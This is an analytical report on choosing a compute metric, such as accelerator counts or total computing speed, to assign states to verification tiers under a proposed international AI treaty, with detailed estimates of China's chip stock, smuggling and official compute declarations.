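# Choosing the compute metric that assigns states to AI verification tiers

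## Verification tiers and the five candidate measures

An international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could limit how far its member states, and the companies in them, develop the most capable AI systems. No such treaty is in force, but researchers have drafted several since 2023, and most of the drafts rely on a cap on the computation used to build one AI model. A cap is of little use unless members can check whether the others comply with it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses "verification" to mean any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance.

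Most development of leading AI models takes place in the United States and China, while many other countries own very little of the necessary hardware. A treaty could therefore inspect some states closely and others lightly. A verification tier is a class of states that have the same reporting and inspection duties under a treaty. The placement metric is the measured quantity that determines a state's tier.

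Computing power, or "compute", is the natural thing to measure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives the usual reasons. Leading models need a lot of compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Compute is also physical, so outsiders can detect, count and withhold it, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. But "compute" can mean chips, speed, electricity or the total computation in a finished job, and a state that ranks high on one of these may rank low on another.

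### From self-declaration to continuous monitoring

The measures in the various proposals fit on a simple ladder.

1. Self-declaration. The state fills in a register of its AI hardware and sends it to the treaty body. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want such a register to give the location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers of the chips, with an update at least every 90 days.
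2. Declaration with outside checks. Auditors or other governments compare what the state has declared with sales records, electricity data and satellite images. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes something similar for companies: they would regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, to safety research and to serving customers, and third-party auditors would verify the reports.
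3. Inspection visits. Inspectors enter the data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips stay where they are. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think states could start on this immediately, provided they let the inspectors in.
4. Continuous on-site monitoring. Inspectors, or their instruments, stay. The options that Scher and colleagues list include tamper-proof cameras, meters for power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms inside the chips, and reruns of declared jobs to confirm that the declarations were true. If the available methods cannot give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off.

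Much of the equipment for the top tier is unfinished. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-center computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors for things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They expect that states could evade the three technical layers until research advances considerably. The layers that rely on people need less preparation. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, likewise find that the methods differ in maturity. For the next few years, close monitoring would therefore depend mostly on foreign inspectors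 inside data centers.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would burden a state much more than filling in a register. The state would have to announce every transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and wait for approval. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and agree in writing before anyone started a training job above a modest size. Companies would worry about exposing trade secrets, and governments about exposing military secrets. Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between openness and security as the central political problem for some of the agreements they study.

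Their draft would apply these duties to every member. In a treaty with tiers, the placement metric would decide which states bear them. Suppose one state has 200,000 AI chips spread evenly over a hundred commercial data centers with no fast links between them, and another has 50,000 chips in a single building. The first state would be inspected if the treaty used the total number of chips, but the second would be if it used the largest connected group, because its largest group has 50,000 chips and the first state's has 2,000. Both governments can work this out before they sign, so negotiators should expect each to argue for the metric that favors it.

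### Units of hardware and units of work

An accelerator is a chip specialized for AI calculation, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on non-integer numbers, such as a multiplication. The size of a job is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

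Accelerators vary widely in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100 chip. Scher and colleagues define the unit as 989 trillion FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, which is close enough to 10^15 FLOP/s for rough estimates. US export controls use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the speed in trillions of FLOP/s by the bit length of the numbers. The H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

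IT power is the electricity available to the servers in a data center, excluding cooling and other overhead. One H100 draws about 700 watts. A facility with 10,000 of them draws around 10 megawatts (MW), according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

A cluster is a set of accelerators connected closely enough to work on one training job. Training means adjusting the millions or billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well, and a training run is the computation that produces or further trains one model. Inference means running a trained model, whether for customers, research or further training. The same accelerators can usually do both training and inference.

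Speed and job size need separate units because neither can be calculated from the other alone. Job size is the number of chips multiplied by the theoretical speed of each chip, the share of that speed actually used, and the running time in seconds. Scher and colleagues assume that developers use 8-bit numbers, on which an H100 runs about twice as fast as on 16-bit ones, and that they get half of the theoretical speed. The doubling and halving cancel out, so each H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, sixteen H100s take two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, while ten thousand take a little over a day. The larger group is 625 times as fast, but both jobs are the same size, so the total alone doesn't show whether the hardware was a rack in an office or an industrial site.

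### The five candidates

Five quantities are plausible placement metrics:

- Number of installed accelerators: a count of the chips in a state's data centers, whatever the speed of each.
- Total computing speed: the combined speed of all those chips, usually in H100-equivalents.
- Largest single cluster: the size of the biggest group of accelerators that can work together on one training job.
- Data-center power capacity: the megawatts of IT power available to the state's data centers.
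- Largest training run: the FLOP total of the biggest run that anyone in the state has carried out.

Chip count, total chip speed and total megawatts are national totals, so every new server for a chatbot or a translation service raises them. The largest cluster and the largest training run are maxima, and a state can double its stock of hardware without changing either. The training run is also the only one of the five that measures an event. Inspectors can return to a data center a year later, but a run ends after weeks or months and leaves mainly records and a model.

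Each of the five measures needs an attribution rule that determines whether a chip counts toward the state where it is located, the state of its owner or the state of its user.

### Three tests for a placement metric

A good placement metric is measurable from outside and hard to misreport, and it tracks frontier capability, meaning the ability to develop models at or near the best in the world at a given time.

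The metric has to be measurable without resident inspectors, because the treaty body must place a state in a tier before it knows whether it has the right to send inspectors there. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral techniques, such as satellite imagery and intelligence work, from cooperative ones, in which the inspected state takes part. They write that governments can use unilateral techniques to learn the broad shape of another state's activity, including its investment in compute and power. But outsiders cannot reliably find out what the machines are calculating. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities of about 10 MW and above, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They add that this figure rests on a single analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

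States have reasons both to overstate and to understate what they have. A government that wants to keep inspectors out, or to protect a secret project, gains by declaring less than it has. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Scher and Thiergart plan for governments that may spend billions of dollars on getting around the checks. They want verification and enforcement to make cheating several orders of magnitude harder, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long.

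The reasons to overstate compute are less obvious, and the argument for them rests more on ordinary incentives than on documented cases. A large figure brings prestige and may attract investors, so a government seeking investment has a motive to count half-built data centers. The treaty could add another reason. Scher and colleagues propose an executive council that would start with the United States and China and might later admit other states with leverage over AI development. A government that wanted a seat would want its compute to look large.

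So the treaty body cannot treat a declared figure as a safe minimum or maximum, and overstatement is easier to catch than understatement. Inspectors can ask a state that declares 50,000 accelerators to show them, but a state that declares 5,000 has no simple way to prove that it owns no others. Baker and colleagues similarly divide verification into confirming declared uses of compute and ruling out undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden capacity is the part most likely to fail as facilities shrink. If a state actively conceals a site, they cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

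The link to frontier capability is loose because a country full of accelerators may be using nearly all of them to serve customers, and because the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to train a model to a fixed level of capability drop by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take about 4 × 10^22 in three years, and a cut-off that nobody updated would allow far more capable systems than its drafters intended. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a set of institutions on the assumption that more compute will keep producing better models. He concedes that they would be much less compelling if that stopped, or if algorithms or training across scattered sites improved greatly.

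The tests also conflict. Satellite images can show a very large power connection, but not whether the site trains models or serves them. The largest training run is much more closely related to capability, but it can't be observed from outside.

### Limits in existing treaty drafts

The treaty drafts already contain numbers that a negotiator might hope to use as boundaries between tiers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals in July 2026. Four concentrate on verification methods and leave the numbers open. The four that set thresholds are the draft by Scher and colleagues and three other works from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table gives their main limits, with speeds converted at 989 trillion FLOP/s per H100-equivalent.

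| Proposal | Training runs banned above | Training runs licensed or monitored above | Speed banned above | Speed licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100e |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100e) | 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100e) |
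| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100e) | 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100e) |

Scher and colleagues would also ban further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would require a license for changes that make an existing model more capable, but do not specify a FLOP threshold.

The highest proposed threshold for banning training runs is a thousand times the lowest. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by Belfield's figure, so two of the four proposals would have forbidden it and two would have allowed it under license. In *A Narrow Path*, the speed limit is in practice tighter than the limit on training runs, because hardware running constantly at 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. At Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s, the same run would take about four months.

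These limits apply to a training run or a set of chips, wherever it is located. Koopmanschap and Barten treat a threshold as the amount of compute at which a violation becomes possible, and they ask for monitoring of every combination of chips above it. The draft by Scher and colleagues similarly would require monitoring of any connected or co-located set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents, in any member state. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), likewise would have banned AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and regulated those above 10^21, with identical duties for every state party. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, also recommends a compute threshold that triggers requirements on AI development.

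Some authors sort states by criteria other than compute. Scher and colleagues separate members from non-members, and only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. They also consider bringing data centers under monitoring in stages, with those above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the following thirty, but this creates tiers of facilities rather than states. Belfield comes closer to tiers of states. Under his plan, a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI, regardless of how much hardware it had. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that the NATO states and China sign and that some states with much weaker AI capability stay out.

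None of these proposals, which are the best developed, assigns states to tiers by a compute number, though a lesser-known draft may. Negotiators also cannot turn a facility limit into a national one without changing its effect. For example, a threshold of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is strict but workable as a trigger for monitoring a single cluster. If the same threshold applied to a country's total compute, it would put almost any country with a well-equipped university computing center in the top tier.

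## Counting accelerators

A count of installed accelerators is the simplest of the five candidates to write into a treaty. It is harder to produce from outside, because nobody can walk through every data center in another country. Analysts reconstruct the stock from commercial and customs records instead:

chips in a country = legal imports + chips made and kept at home + smuggled imports − re-exports − retired chips

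### From factory output to a national total

Koopmanschap and Barten list the handful of companies that nearly every advanced AI chip passes through. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Inspectors at these companies' sites could count new chips as they leave.

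Without such inspectors, analysts estimate the number of chips from financial data. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, does this for Nvidia. Epoch starts with Nvidia's revenue from AI computing, which was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. It splits that revenue among chip models using the company's remarks to investors, then divides each part by an estimated price. Through October 2025, excluding chips for China, this gave 4.3 million chips of the H100 generation and 2.54 million of its successor, Blackwell. Figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, work out to 4 million and 3 million. Epoch's estimate was therefore about 8% too high for the H100 generation, 15% too low for Blackwell, and within 3% on the total. The H100 comparison is a weaker test, though, because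 Epoch had already adjusted its price assumptions in light of Huang's figure.

Other designers disclose less. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI estimates what Google pays its supplier Broadcom and divides by an estimated chip price, based on manufacturing cost and profit margin. For Amazon, it starts from about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two large campuses, guesses that these are half of all such chips, and estimates a total of 2 to 3 million. For Huawei, it relies on other analysts, whose figures for 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department put output at 200,000 chips and the research firm SemiAnalysis at about 805,000. Epoch AI suspects that the lower figure covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. For most of the intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top is about twice the bottom.

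These numbers can be checked against component supply because the supply chain is concentrated. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes how Epoch calculates the memory, packaging and processor wafers that its sales estimates would require, and compares them with what the industry could supply. The check is rough, however. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley used packaging allocations to predict that Amazon would get 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that year, but You and colleagues now think the number was about 2 million.

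The next step is to divide world sales among countries, for which the records are worse. Customs codes are too broad to separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas, a website on trade statistics. Two countries may also record different values for the same trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

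Analysts mostly don't subtract retired chips from their totals. You et al. assume that a chip lasts three to six years but leave dead chips in the total, reasoning that sales have grown so fast that old chips make up little of it. This is reasonable for estimating world computing power today. It would be less reasonable for a chip count, in which a worn-out chip from 2020 counts as much as a new one, and it would fail under a treaty that stopped the growth. If a country bought the same number of chips every year and each lasted five years, a ledger that never removed any would show twice the real stock after ten years.

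### The chips inside China

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a 2026 analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, is the most detailed public attempt to inventory a country's AI chips. It breaks down the stock by chip model and reports it in H100-equivalents, but it also gives unit numbers for most models, which allow a rough count of chips. The unit number for smuggled chips below is from Epoch AI's later comparison of the estimates.

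| Origin | Chips | H100e | 90% range in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally abroad | 1.97 million | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 0.38 million | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 2.45 million | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Total | 4.8 million | 1.82 million | |

Estimates of legal purchases have the narrowest range because the sellers are public companies and Nvidia made special models for China after the United States restricted exports in October 2022. Most of the remaining doubt concerns the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before then, so analysts have to guess China's share. The H20, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia sold in China until April 2025, accounts for about 1.5 million of the 1.97 million legal chips but less than half of their combined speed.

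ChinaTalk counts domestic chips by adding up company reports and analysts' figures. Huawei supplied about 1.25 million, and nine smaller makers together supplied nearly as many. The smaller makers' chips are slow, so they provide less than a quarter of the total computing speed of domestic chips. ChinaTalk is unsure whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds, and this uncertainty affects the H100e column but not the count.

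The table leaves out about a million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad, because those chips count toward China only under some attribution rules. It also does not subtract burnt-out chips.

Smuggled chips make up about 8% of the chip count but a quarter of total speed, because smugglers prefer the best models. Errors in the smuggling estimate therefore affect total speed much more than the count. If smuggling moves from the bottom of its range to the top and the other rows stay fixed, the count rises by 18%, from 4.6 to 5.4 million chips, while total speed rises by 74%, from 1.56 to 2.71 million H100e. The count is steadier only because it gives little weight to the chips most useful for frontier work, so its steadiness is a weak reason to prefer it.

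### How many chips smugglers moved

The range for smuggling is wide because of how it is estimated. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) extrapolated from known cases and estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk used that figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025. During that work, news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, and the median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents.

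Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher median, 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. For the export side, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and press investigations and got about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It then had to assume what share of all smuggling comes to light, and chose a median of 25% and a range from 10% to 80%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any other correction, the known cases would mean a total of about 350,000 H100e if investigators catch 80% of smuggling and 2.8 million if they catch 10%, and no evidence available today shows which is closer.

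The other calculation starts from the dealers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in 2024 (somewhere between 38 and 150) by the number of chips each sold in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e from the export calculation and 700,000 from the dealer calculation.

The overlap between these results is mildly reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. Some cases appear on both sides, Epoch AI drew on CNAS for its dealer model, and ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS. Searches of open records give only a lower bound. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined six months of government records and concluded that its tally almost certainly understates the true volume.

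If a treaty set a tier boundary at 2 million H100e located in a country, China would fall below it using ChinaTalk's median for smuggling (1.82 million in total) but above it using Epoch AI's median with the other rows unchanged (2.02 million). Neither estimate is precise enough to justify China's placement, and a single indictment could change the smuggling estimate enough to reverse it.

China would be in the top tier under any sensible boundary, so the hard cases in practice are smaller states on the trade routes. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. When Nvidia cataloged the company's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none reached China. If a country's only accelerators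 were Megaspeed's, a boundary at 100,000 chips would put it in the upper tier by import records and in the lower tier by a physical count.

### What counts as one chip

A modern accelerator is a package that may hold more than one die, a separate piece of silicon that carries the circuits. Each Blackwell package has two. Huang's slide gave 6 million Blackwell GPUs because he was counting dies, so You and colleagues halved the number to compare it with their own.

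Nvidia has switched between counting packages and counting dies in its product names. It named its Blackwell rack NVL72 after the 72 packages inside. At its 2025 developer conference, it announced that the next generation, Vera Rubin, would be called NVL144, although the rack still had 72 packages. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* reports Huang's explanation that the company would now count dies. By the 2026 conference the name was back to NVL72, as HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* records. A state with a thousand of these racks has 72,000 accelerators if packages are counted and 144,000 if dies are counted. A treaty would have to define which unit counts, and the package is the better choice because factories ship packages and inspectors can see them.

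An accelerator count also depends on which chips it includes. Some AI developers use gaming cards, but Epoch AI leaves them out of its sales data, and Koopmanschap and Barten exclude them from their analysis of enforcement. Epoch AI also tracks only five designers, so it misses the nine smaller Chinese makers in ChinaTalk's ledger and the hundreds of thousands of chips that Meta has designed and deployed for its own use. These omissions barely affect estimates of world computing power, but they can greatly change a national count. Without the nine smaller makers, China's domestic total falls from 2.45 million to 1.25 million chips. Setting a minimum speed per chip would shorten the list of chips to count, but drafters would have to keep revising the minimum, and a state near a tier boundary would have an interest in where it was set.

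Chips in storage are easy to overlook too. Epoch AI excludes Nvidia's own inventory, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. It estimates that the cloud company CoreWeave had tens of thousands of GPUs waiting for electricity at that time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* compares about 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 with about 16 million in operation, assuming that chips take a quarter of a year to go into service. A metric that covered only installed chips would miss about a fifth of the stock, and a state could raise its count within weeks by installing chips it had stored. Counting chips from delivery would avoid both problems.

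### A confusion of units in the literature

Koopmanschap and Barten write that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world, that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to owners outside China, and that 1.12 million belong to China. Epoch AI's data confirm that these numbers are H100-equivalents (H100e), not chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, which is 14.3 million of the 20.2 million. Adding Epoch AI's 550,000 H100e for the AI company xAI and roughly 850,000 for CoreWeave gives 15.7 million. China's 1.12 million is 5.5% of the total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's share at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips.

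The error may do little harm worldwide, because slow and fast chips partly offset each other, but it can be large for a single country. The legal Nvidia and AMD chips in ChinaTalk's ledger, together with Huawei's, total about 3.2 million, nearly three times the "1.12 million chips" that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China. For a country that bought only the newest hardware, the error would instead overstate the number of chips. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* equates them with 2 million H100e.

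ChinaTalk made a similar mistake when it entered CNAS's estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips as 140,000 H100e. About a third of those chips were probably A100s, which are less than a third as fast as an H100. Epoch AI converts the CNAS estimate to 103,000 H100e. If specialists mix up the units in published work, a treaty that uses "chips" in one article and "H100-equivalents" in another will cause disputes between governments, which have much more at stake.

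### What a registry would add

A registry would replace most of this inference with a list. In the version Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the treaty body follows every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data center. Each package would be one entry, so a chip in a warehouse would already be on the list, and an owner could remove a dead chip by showing it to an inspector. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations, six include production tracking, and only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips.

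Parts of such a system have precedents. Malaysia's trade minister said in 2025 that the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips arriving there (Fortune, 2025). An appendix to CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes draft additions to US export rules that would create a chip notification requirement. Nvidia's own catalog of Megaspeed's sites revealed the gap in Megaspeed's stock, which import records alone could not have shown.

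New chips are much easier to register than old ones. A new chip has to pass through one of a few factories, whereas old ones are already scattered around the world, and knowing who bought them doesn't reveal where they are. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, Epoch AI could link about 78% of world AI computing power to named companies but had located data centers holding only 15%. Its search covered only large sites, so a more thorough search would locate more.

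The old stock becomes less important if sales keep growing. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the whole stock grows at that rate, a registry that starts with only new chips will cover 60% of computing power after one year and 84% after two. A treaty that slowed production would also slow this growth in coverage, and unregistered chips would then matter until they wore out.

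The other gap is that a registry at TSMC would miss chips made entirely in China unless China admitted inspectors to its own plants. These chips are currently a small share of world output. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. But they are a large share of China's own stock, since half of the chips in the ledger are domestic.

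### The count as a placement metric

Outside estimates of a country's accelerator count, made without a registry, can distinguish countries that differ tenfold but not countries that differ by a third. They are most accurate for states that buy openly from American companies and least accurate for states with their own chip industry or a busy black market, where a treaty body would most want to be sure.

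A registry would help detect understatement, the harder kind of misreporting to catch, because a state would have to explain why chips shipped to its territory are no longer there. It could not help with chips that were never registered.

Counting accelerators is weakest as a measure of frontier capability. A count treats an H20 and a Blackwell B200 as equal, although the B200 is about 17 times as fast by the H100e measure. China could replace its 1.5 million H20s with about 90,000 B200s, keep the same total speed, and reduce that part of its count by 94%. This would require no deception, since data-center operators routinely replace old chips with fewer, faster ones. A state could therefore drop into a lighter tier by modernizing, even as its hardware became more suitable for training large models.

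## Adding up computing speed

Weighting each accelerator by its speed solves the modernization problem, because a state that replaces slow chips with fewer fast ones keeps the same total. Total computing speed is a sum over chip types:

total speed = (number of type A × speed of one A) + (number of type B × speed of one B) + …

The chip numbers come from the same ledgers and registries as a plain count and contain the same errors. The speeds come from manufacturers' published specifications, which list several speeds for a single chip. The choice among them can change a national total severalfold.

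### The sum for chips in China

ChinaTalk divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. These are the largest entries among the chips that China bought legally or made itself:

| Chip | Number | Speed of one chip (H100e) | Total (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 0.15 | 224,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 0.77 | 499,000 |
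| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 0.34 | 202,000 |
| Alibaba T-Head chips | 470,000 | 0.15 | 70,500 |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 319,000 | 0.32 | 101,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 1.00 | 116,000 |

H20s outnumber Ascend 910Cs by 2.3 to 1, but the 910Cs have 2.2 times the total speed because each is rated about five times as fast. Suppose one state owned only these H20s and another only these 910Cs. A boundary at a million chips would put only the H20 owner in the upper tier, while a boundary at 300,000 H100e would put only the 910C owner there.

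### Number formats and sparsity

AI chips can calculate with numbers stored in 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers are less exact, but halving their length typically doubles the operations per second. *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代* (Yang, 2026) describes a Huawei machine with 1,024 Ascend 950 chips that runs at 1 exaFLOPS (EFLOPS, or 10^18 FLOP/s) on 8-bit numbers and 2 EFLOPS on 4-bit ones. Epoch AI lists a planned phase of xAI's Colossus 2 data center at 2,800 EFLOPS in 8-bit, 1,400 in 16-bit and 690 in 32-bit arithmetic. A state that declared a speed without a format could double or halve its total by switching formats.

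Total processing performance (TPP) removes most of this ambiguity. The draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step is one multiplication and one addition, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of two. An H100 performs about 495 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16 = 15,840. This is slightly above 15,824 because the draft rounds the chip's speed up. The H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are half as long, so its TPP stays the same. Huawei's machine likewise has a TPP of 8 million in either format, or about 505 H100e.

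The doubling rule has exceptions. A chip that matches the H100 on 16-bit numbers but processes 8-bit numbers no faster than 16-bit ones would count as one H100e under the draft's 16-bit definition and as half of one under ChinaTalk's 8-bit definition. A chip could also have extra circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which would make its 4-bit TPP higher than its 16-bit TPP. Using each chip's highest TPP would make understatement harder, but it would inflate the score of a chip whose fastest format developers use only for inference.

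Sparsity can add another factor of two. Many accelerators can skip multiplications by zero when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the doubled speed. The draft counts only the non-sparse speed. Its numbers could still be confusing, because 15,840 is both the TPP of one H100 and the combined speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of FLOP/s, which is the draft's limit for an unmonitored cluster.

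### What the Chinese government has declared

China publishes its total computing speed several times a year, though no treaty requires it to. Its figures show what can go wrong when a state declares this metric, even if nobody intends to mislead.

The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), defines computing power as the sum of general computing, supercomputing and "intelligent" (AI) computing. It set a target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, 35% of it intelligent, but did not specify a number format. At the end of 2024 the ministry put the total at 280 EFLOPS, including 90 of intelligent computing, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). The National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) specifies that the 280 EFLOPS figure is for 32-bit arithmetic.

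The ministry's next figure for intelligent computing, published by the Digital China Summit (2025), was 748 EFLOPS in the first quarter of 2025. A country cannot install eight times its existing AI hardware in three months, so the ministry almost certainly switched from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. According to Gu, the research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur had already estimated 725 EFLOPS for 2024, which would fit a 16-bit count. The ministry also described the 748 EFLOPS as 35% of China's total computing power. That would make the total about 2,100 EFLOPS, compared with 280 a few months earlier, so the percentage was probably still based on 32-bit figures.

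In August 2025 a Chinese vice minister announced a figure of 788 EFLOPS for the end of June. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reports the speech without giving a number format, while Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels the figure 16-bit. Later data support that label. The National Bureau of Statistics' *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026) gives 2,185 EFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic for June 2026, up 177% in a year, which implies about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025.

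In January 2026, another vice minister put China's intelligent computing power at 1,590 EFLOPS for the end of 2025, and the account by China Daily (2026) again gives no number format. The National Data Administration's annual report specified the format in June, giving the figure as 1.59 million petaFLOPS (1,590 EFLOPS) in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Gao (2026) in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*. The English summary in CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) again omits the format.

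With the format settled, the conversion is a division by 989 trillion FLOP/s. The March figure below comes from CGTN (2026).

| End of | Official total (EFLOPS, 16-bit) | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 0.80 million |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1.61 million |
| March 2026 | 1,880 | 1.90 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 2.21 million |

ChinaTalk's inventory of chips inside China came to 1.82 million H100e. The official total for December 2025 is about 12% lower, which is close agreement for two sums built in different ways. The official figure lies between ChinaTalk's totals without smuggled chips (1.36 million) and with them, but ChinaTalk's error ranges are much wider than the gap, so this doesn't show that the government counts some smuggled chips. ChinaTalk also made a separate estimate from the compute that Chinese companies need to train and serve their models. Both of its methods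 gave about 2.8 million H100e once chips rented abroad were included, though it considers that number accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

The growth in the official series is harder to explain than its level. Between June and December 2025 the total rose by about 0.81 million H100e, equal to 45% of ChinaTalk's entire inventory, although Nvidia's H20 sales had stopped in April. Factories and smugglers may have delivered that many chips, owners may have installed chips they had stored, or officials may have counted more of the hardware that already existed. *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB* (Gao, 2025) reports that China's national monitoring platform covered 857,000 petaFLOPS in December 2025. By the end of March it covered 1.37 million, an increase of 60%, while the national total grew by 18%. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the rise in the national total also came from counting more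 existing hardware.

Chinese officials also give different totals. The director of the National Institute of Data Development put the total at 2,400 EFLOPS for the end of June 2026 (Internet Info Agency, 2026), 10% above the ministry's figure for the same date. The difference is about 217,000 H100e, nearly as much computing power as all of China's H20s provide.

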